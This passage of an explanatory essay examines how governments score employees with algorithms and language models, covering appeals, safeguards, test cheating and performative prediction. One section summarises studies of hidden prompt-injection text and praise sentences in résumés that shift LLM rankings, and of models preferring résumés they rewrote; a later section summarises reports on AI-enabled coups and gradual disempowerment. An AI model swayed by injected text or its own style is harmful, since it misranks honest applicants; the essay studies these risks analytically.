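The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms and explains that people complain about the result instead, because they can't see that software helped to produce it. Green adds that a right to human review helps only those who know about it, can afford to pursue it and can wait. Some employees, such as American career staff in the new category of policy posts, don't have the usual right to appeal a dismissal.

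In the Australian promotion reviews, one of the few examples with clear numbers, committees overturned 11 of 115 decisions. But the success rate on appeal is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 dismissals and 200 are wrong. Fifty people appeal, and 30 of them, all wrongly dismissed, win. The success rate is 60 per cent, even though only 20 per cent of the dismissals were wrong, and 170 of the wrong ones still stand.

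A better way to find errors is to recheck cases whether or not anyone has complained. Michigan did this after its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 accusations that the software decided alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of 22,589 in which a person played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. As in the experiments, though, human involvement seems to have prevented many errors but still left an error rate that no agency should accept.

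The people who hear appeals can defer to software too. Citron argues that hearing officers tend to presume a computer is right, and that the usual impartiality rules, which disqualify officers with a financial interest in a case, don't address this. She would train officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. Green's evidence suggests that training will have a limited effect. Written reasons look more promising, because the officer has to do some work to produce them. They are different from the explanations of an algorithm that made people in Green's studies more trusting.

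### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards are most common in reform proposals. They catch different mistakes, so an agency that adopts only one will leave some employees unprotected.

| Safeguard | Wrong data or faulty code | An unlucky year | An error that recurs every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to have the score recomputed | Usually catches it | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it |
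| Published error rates | Don't catch it | Show how common it is, but not whom it affected | Show it only if someone has studied it |
| Using a low score only to open an inquiry | May catch it if the score conflicts with other evidence | Often catches it | Often catches it |
| Independent audit of the whole system | Catches it if the auditor reruns the system | Shows how common it is | Can find it for groups, but rarely for one person |

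Agencies object that letting an expert inspect their software costs too much for one employee's case. Citron answers that courts count only the benefit to that employee. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000, a wrongly dismissed teacher loses $60,000, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a software fault caused her low score. The expected benefit to her is 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000, so a court weighing costs and benefits would refuse to order the inspection. But if the same fault would eventually lead to the dismissal of 40 teachers, the expected benefit is $480,000, because correcting the program once protects all of them.

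The argument is good for faults in code, but it doesn't extend to bad luck, which someone has to find separately in each case. Recomputing is also a weak check on a language model's rating. If a second run gives a different answer, neither answer is the correct one, and if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can repeat the first run.

**Publishing error rates.** An appeal panel needs to know what share of the flagged teachers are actually average. A district could truthfully announce that its cut-off flags only 2.3 per cent of average teachers, even when 46 per cent of the teachers it flags are average. Citron also warns that agencies tend to look for only one kind of error. If a terrorist boards a plane, officials will study why the no-fly list missed him, but probably not why it matched a four-year-old. Personnel decisions have the same problem, because a weak teacher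 who stays keeps producing low scores, while a good teacher who is dismissed produces no more scores that could reveal the mistake.

Citron recommends that agencies test their software on invented cases with known answers. This is useful for impact estimates because a real employee's true impact is unknown. A district can simulate teachers with impacts it has chosen, add realistic random variation, and count how many the model places on the wrong side of the cut-off. This test can't show whether the model's assumptions about real classrooms are true.

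**Opening an inquiry** is the only one of the four that brings in new evidence about the particular person. It requires staff who know the work well enough to judge it, and agencies often automate to employ fewer of them. Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43 per cent after automating its benefits. Citron and Ryan Calo argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency undermines the case for its existence when it gives up the expertise that justified its powers.

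An inquiry can also become a formality if the investigator knows that the computer has already flagged the person. A district could reduce this risk by also sending observers to some teachers with ordinary scores, without telling the observers which teachers were flagged. If the observers found serious problems about as often in both groups, the district would also learn that the scores did not help identify weak teachers.

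In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) want regulators to be able to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and people to have a real chance to challenge their scores. Green would require an agency, before buying a tool, to show in experiments that its staff decide better with it than without it, and then to obtain public approval. His model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For decisions that require a lot of discretion, he would have humans decide alone, even if the algorithm is trustworthy, unless rigorous research shows that adding it helps. Judging who deserves a public post would normally be one of those decisions.

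Caputo is more optimistic about AI in government and wants courts to reward agencies that audit it well. Each agency would keep a file on every system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If the agency had audited a system to a set standard, judges would defer to the audit instead of to the officials' expertise. One audit can cover many decisions, which matters because US agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI. A substantial change to the model would require a new procedure, so if a model grades an agency's staff, its supplier could not quietly replace it halfway through the year.

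Judges might defer to auditors as readily as hearing officers defer to computers. An audit may also accurately find that 95 per cent of a system's flags are correct. That helps a court decide whether the agency may use the system, but an employee who says she was wrongly flagged still needs someone to look at her case.

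## What changes once careers depend on the estimate?

When an agency tests an estimate before adopting it, the people assessed have nothing to gain or lose from the result. Once jobs depend on the estimate, people try to raise their own figures, and the agency gets no further data on the performance of anyone it dismisses or turns away. The estimate can also start to change the performance it measures, and whoever controls the formula gains influence over who works for the state. Researchers have directly observed people cheating to raise their figures, but the worry about political control still rests mostly on argument.

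### Cheating on the tests behind the estimate

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more public decisions depend on a number, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work that officials want to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors who earned more when pupils' scores rose were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

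In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) measured how common test cheating by school staff was in Chicago. They had elementary pupils' answers to every question on a standardised test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled or fell the next, and whose answer sheets showed unusual patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers. Either can happen by chance, so they estimated how often both would occur together in honest classes and counted the excess. They concluded that staff cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

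In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Around the same time, it began requiring pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. The probability of cheating on any one test had been about 1.1 per cent. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised that probability by about 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. Classes with good earlier results showed no clear change. A school that stayed on probation could lose its whole staff, but the city had never done this to an elementary school, so even a remote threat seems to have had an effect.

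In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to retest under close supervision (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). The most suspicious classes scored 16.2 points lower in reading than they had a few weeks before, a drop larger than pupils' normal gain in a year. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains in reading. This is strong evidence that the method had found cheating and not just good teaching.

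Chicago's rules threatened schools and pupils more than individual teachers. In Atlanta, staff were under more personal pressure to meet test targets. Investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported in 2011 that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed, and blamed the district's targets and a culture of fear. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

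Jacob and Levitt calculated that cheating was too rare to have much effect on Chicago's average scores, but it could still badly distort an honest teacher's value-added estimate. Suppose a teacher cheats and raises her class's scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole class then moves to an honest colleague. If the model gives earlier scores a weight of 0.8, its prediction for these pupils will be 0.24 standard deviations too high. With the reliability and spread that Chetty and colleagues found in maths, that shortfall would put an exactly average colleague in about the lowest 13 per cent of teachers.

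Impact estimates should in principle prevent one common form of gaming. Employment offices that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs found that staff concentrated on the easiest cases. An impact estimate gives little credit for those, because it subtracts the result the model predicts would have happened anyway. But that prediction is based only on the records, so staff could still gain by choosing clients who look difficult on paper but seem capable in person.

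### Writing for an AI reader

It is much easier to influence a language model that reads what people write about themselves than to change test answers, which takes some effort and risk. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that in AI résumé screening, the person being evaluated supplies the evaluator's input. An employee also supplies the input when her manager pastes her list of achievements into a chatbot.

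Some applicants already hide text in their résumés, such as white text on a white page, which software can read but people can't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text in about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the hidden passages gave the software no instructions and only added content such as extra skills. The share of résumés with hidden text peaked in 2024, but the number kept growing because people sent more résumés. The data came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that also employs one of the researchers, and they don't show how many applicants benefited from hiding text.

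*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that applicants can raise their ranking by adding a sentence of praise to their résumés. In the experiment, two language models ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When the candidates were equally qualified, adding a sentence that called one of them exceptionally well qualified moved that résumé up about four places with one model and less than one place with the other. Weaker candidates sometimes overtook stronger ones. The advantage nearly vanished once most candidates used the trick. Honest applicants might then lose out, but the experiment didn't measure this. Both models were older or cheaper ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

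Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. When the models evaluated the résumés, most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore where a text came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17 to 63 per cent. The models tested date from about 2024, so an agency would have to repeat the test on the model it uses now.

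An agency that tests its software on old applications would miss both problems. People wrote those applications for human readers, so they contain few hidden messages and little text written by the model that now scores them.

### The results nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 posts. Software chooses the 200, and 140 of them, or 70 per cent, do the job well. Whether the software helped depends on how many of the 800 rejected applicants would also have done well, which the agency's records don't show. If 70 per cent would have, the software was no better than a lottery. If only 45 per cent would have, it helped a lot. If 80 per cent would have, the agency should have hired from the people it rejected.

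The agency could test whether the software works by giving some posts to rejected applicants chosen by lottery. If it filled 50 of the 200 posts this way, it could estimate those applicants' success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell 45 per cent from 70. If the software did work, the agency would end up with about 12 fewer good employees. A law that requires appointment on merit might not allow the lottery.

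Dismissals hide mistakes in the same way, since a good teacher who has been dismissed produces no more scores. The mistakes a district can still see are the weak teachers it kept, so if it adjusts its cut-off in response to them, it will tend to make the cut-off stricter each time.

The gap also affects the next version of the software. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, trains its models on people employers have already hired. If the software assesses some group badly and people in that group stop applying, later versions will have even less data about them.

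Records can also mislead when someone has already acted on a problem. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a district gives its weakest new teachers a mentor, a weak start may look harmless in its records, and software trained on those records could lead the district to stop the mentoring.

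### Estimates that change what they measure

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that affect the outcome they forecast. In their example, a bank thinks a customer is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They measure the error of such a model like this:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

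θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's record and outcome, ℓ for the size of the model's error about that person, and E for the average. D(θ) is the population of records and outcomes that results once people act on the model. An ordinary test uses data from before anyone used the model, so the population is fixed. Here the population changes with θ, so a model can do well on old data and badly in use.

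An estimate can also predict results accurately because it helps cause them. Suppose a teacher's real impact is −0.10, and her school gives her less support because of her low estimate, so that each year her pupils' results equal her real impact plus half of her latest estimate. Her first estimate is −0.10, so her next results are −0.15. The district updates the estimate to −0.15, and her results fall to −0.175. They settle at −0.20, because −0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.20. The estimate then predicts her results perfectly, although it caused half of the shortfall. Chetty and colleagues' method of following teachers who change schools would not reveal this if her rating moved with her and the new school treated her the same way.

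Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" when retraining it on the results of its own use would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people don't change their behaviour too much in response to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may keep changing the model indefinitely. A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available, and the proof doesn't cover whether people are treated well when the model is used.

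The teacher in this example loses out even though nobody cheats, which is one way performative prediction differs from gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The effect can also be desirable. In Washington, teachers whose low ratings put them at risk of dismissal had better ratings the next year if they stayed. If their teaching really improved, a forecast that they would stay weak was wrong because officials had acted on it. This is probably the clearest observed case of such an effect on public employees. The downward spiral is mathematically possible, but how often it happens to teachers is unknown.

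Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, where a predictor becomes more accurate by finding patterns in how people behave, and steering, where it does so by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. "Performative power" is their term for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A state that employs most of a country's teachers probably has a lot of this power, since a teacher who dislikes the scoring system has few other possible employers.

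### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think these problems are reason enough to distrust a whole class of systems. They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them on that basis. Their search of 387 reports, articles and web pages produced 47 possible examples, from which they chose eight important ones, including tools for hiring, bail and child protection. They raise seven objections:

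- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data measure a substitute for what officials care about.
- The people in the data differ from the people whom the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Technical fixes can't remove unequal error rates between groups.
- A proper right to contest decisions uses up the savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

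They illustrate the last objection with a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the rule would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. Concern about this helped defeat the proposal.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can answer the objections. But the evidence is only partial or circumstantial for many combinations of system and objection, including every objection to a life insurance tool. They attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. That is a fair explanation, but missing evidence doesn't show that the objections hold. Their conclusion about legitimacy is a claim about who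 should bear the burden of proof, so better data alone wouldn't settle it.

An impact estimate partly answers the first objection, because it aims to measure the difference a person makes. Wang and colleagues argue that public decisions nearly always require this kind of causal knowledge. They dispute Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that many policy problems resemble the decision to carry an umbrella, and say they have found none that do. If they are right, officials have a good reason to prefer impact estimates to forecasts. The other six objections still apply. Value-added scores clearly illustrate the second, because they rely on test scores, which are only a proxy for education.

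Human judgement shares several of these faults. A head teacher also never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, may mistake confidence for ability, and can fall for flattery. Wang and colleagues accept that human decisions are inconsistent, costly and often biased, but they mainly compare the software with its developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, whereas an agency has to compare it with the managers it already has. In Philadelphia, the benefits of using software to rank police recruits were small, but it still did better than the department's own ranking.

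The strongest difference between a formula and head teachers' judgment is probably scale. A formula repeats its mistake everywhere it is used, as Italy's teacher software did, and anyone who learns to game it can do so in every school. Head teachers make different mistakes, so a teacher who can't impress one may impress another. But researchers can find and measure a formula's consistent mistake, as the dispute over value-added models showed, while head teachers' individual prejudices are harder to study.

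### Who controls the formula

A formula that applies to everyone can still be chosen to favour or remove particular people. Suppose a ministry scores its building inspectors from 0 to 100 for speed and thoroughness, and will dismiss whichever of two inspectors, Petra and Quentin, has the lower overall score. Petra has 40 for speed and 90 for thoroughness, and Quentin has 80 and 60. If speed counts for 40 per cent of the total, Petra scores 70 and Quentin 68. If it counts for 50 per cent, Petra scores 65 and Quentin 70. A minister who finds Petra's inspections inconvenient can try out different weights in private, then announce that the ministry now values speed and thoroughness equally, without mentioning her.

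He could do the same by changing the outcome, the years of data or, with a language model, the wording of the prompt. This example is hypothetical, and officials are not known to have done this with an impact estimate. The closest observed case is Fox's prompt at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which produced labels rather than impact estimates.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that the structure of a ranking can affect how different groups fare, even if officials treat everyone within a category alike. The paper models scarce public services, but the arithmetic is the same for posts. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 50 posts. Of the 50 candidates from the north, 40 are in category A and 10 in category B. Of the 50 from the south, 10 are in A and 40 in B. If everyone in A comes first, 80 per cent of northerners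 and 20 per cent of southerners get a post. If each category instead gets 25 posts, assigned by lottery, candidates from both regions have a 50 per cent chance.

The person with this control may be a developer rather than a minister. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies buying such systems often don't realise they are delegating policy to the developers.

Merit-based civil service laws are meant to keep politicians from filling government jobs with their supporters. The US Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams for some federal posts and protected the people in those posts from being fired for refusing to give a party money or services. There is good evidence that such rules matter. In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), the economist Guo Xu found that British colonial governors with connections to their superior were given colonies with higher salaries, and then raised less revenue.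 Both differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments.

An impact estimate could support these laws, because a published formula leaves less room for favours than a private conversation. It could also weaken them by giving a minister a neutral-looking reason to dismiss a protected official for political reasons. Normally he has to find a failing that the official can dispute at a hearing, but with an estimate he could cite her low score. To show that the score was not neutral, she would have to prove why someone chose the formula's weights, and the evidence is likely to be in emails she has never seen. The effect on these laws therefore depends largely on whether the people who set the formula are independent of the people who benefit from the vacancies.

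*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who seizes power has so far needed the cooperation of many other people, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or a small group had sole access to the best ones. The report does not focus on personnel scores, but a leader who controlled them could weaken the same check with much simpler software, by replacing reluctant officials with willing ones.

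*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, warns that citizens could lose influence over their governments without anyone planning it. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and cooperation. The paper argues that as AI replaces people in more and more roles, governments will have less need to listen to citizens, and competition will push each institution to hand more decisions to AI even if nobody wants the overall result. An agency that promotes staff by AI impact scores might contribute to this, since its future managers would be people who had benefited from the scores and had little reason to question them.

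Both works argue about what could happen, and neither relies on a case where it already has. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive optimisation, give reasons for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in important decisions, people to keep control of it, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. Governments can also purge staff without AI, as the standard letters to American probationary employees in 2025 showed. And courts have stopped some misuse, in Houston and at the humanities endowment.

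The courts were slow, though. The humanities grantees waited 13 months for a ruling, and Italy's substitute teachers waited about four years. In that time, a government that controlled the formula could replace many of an agency's senior officials.
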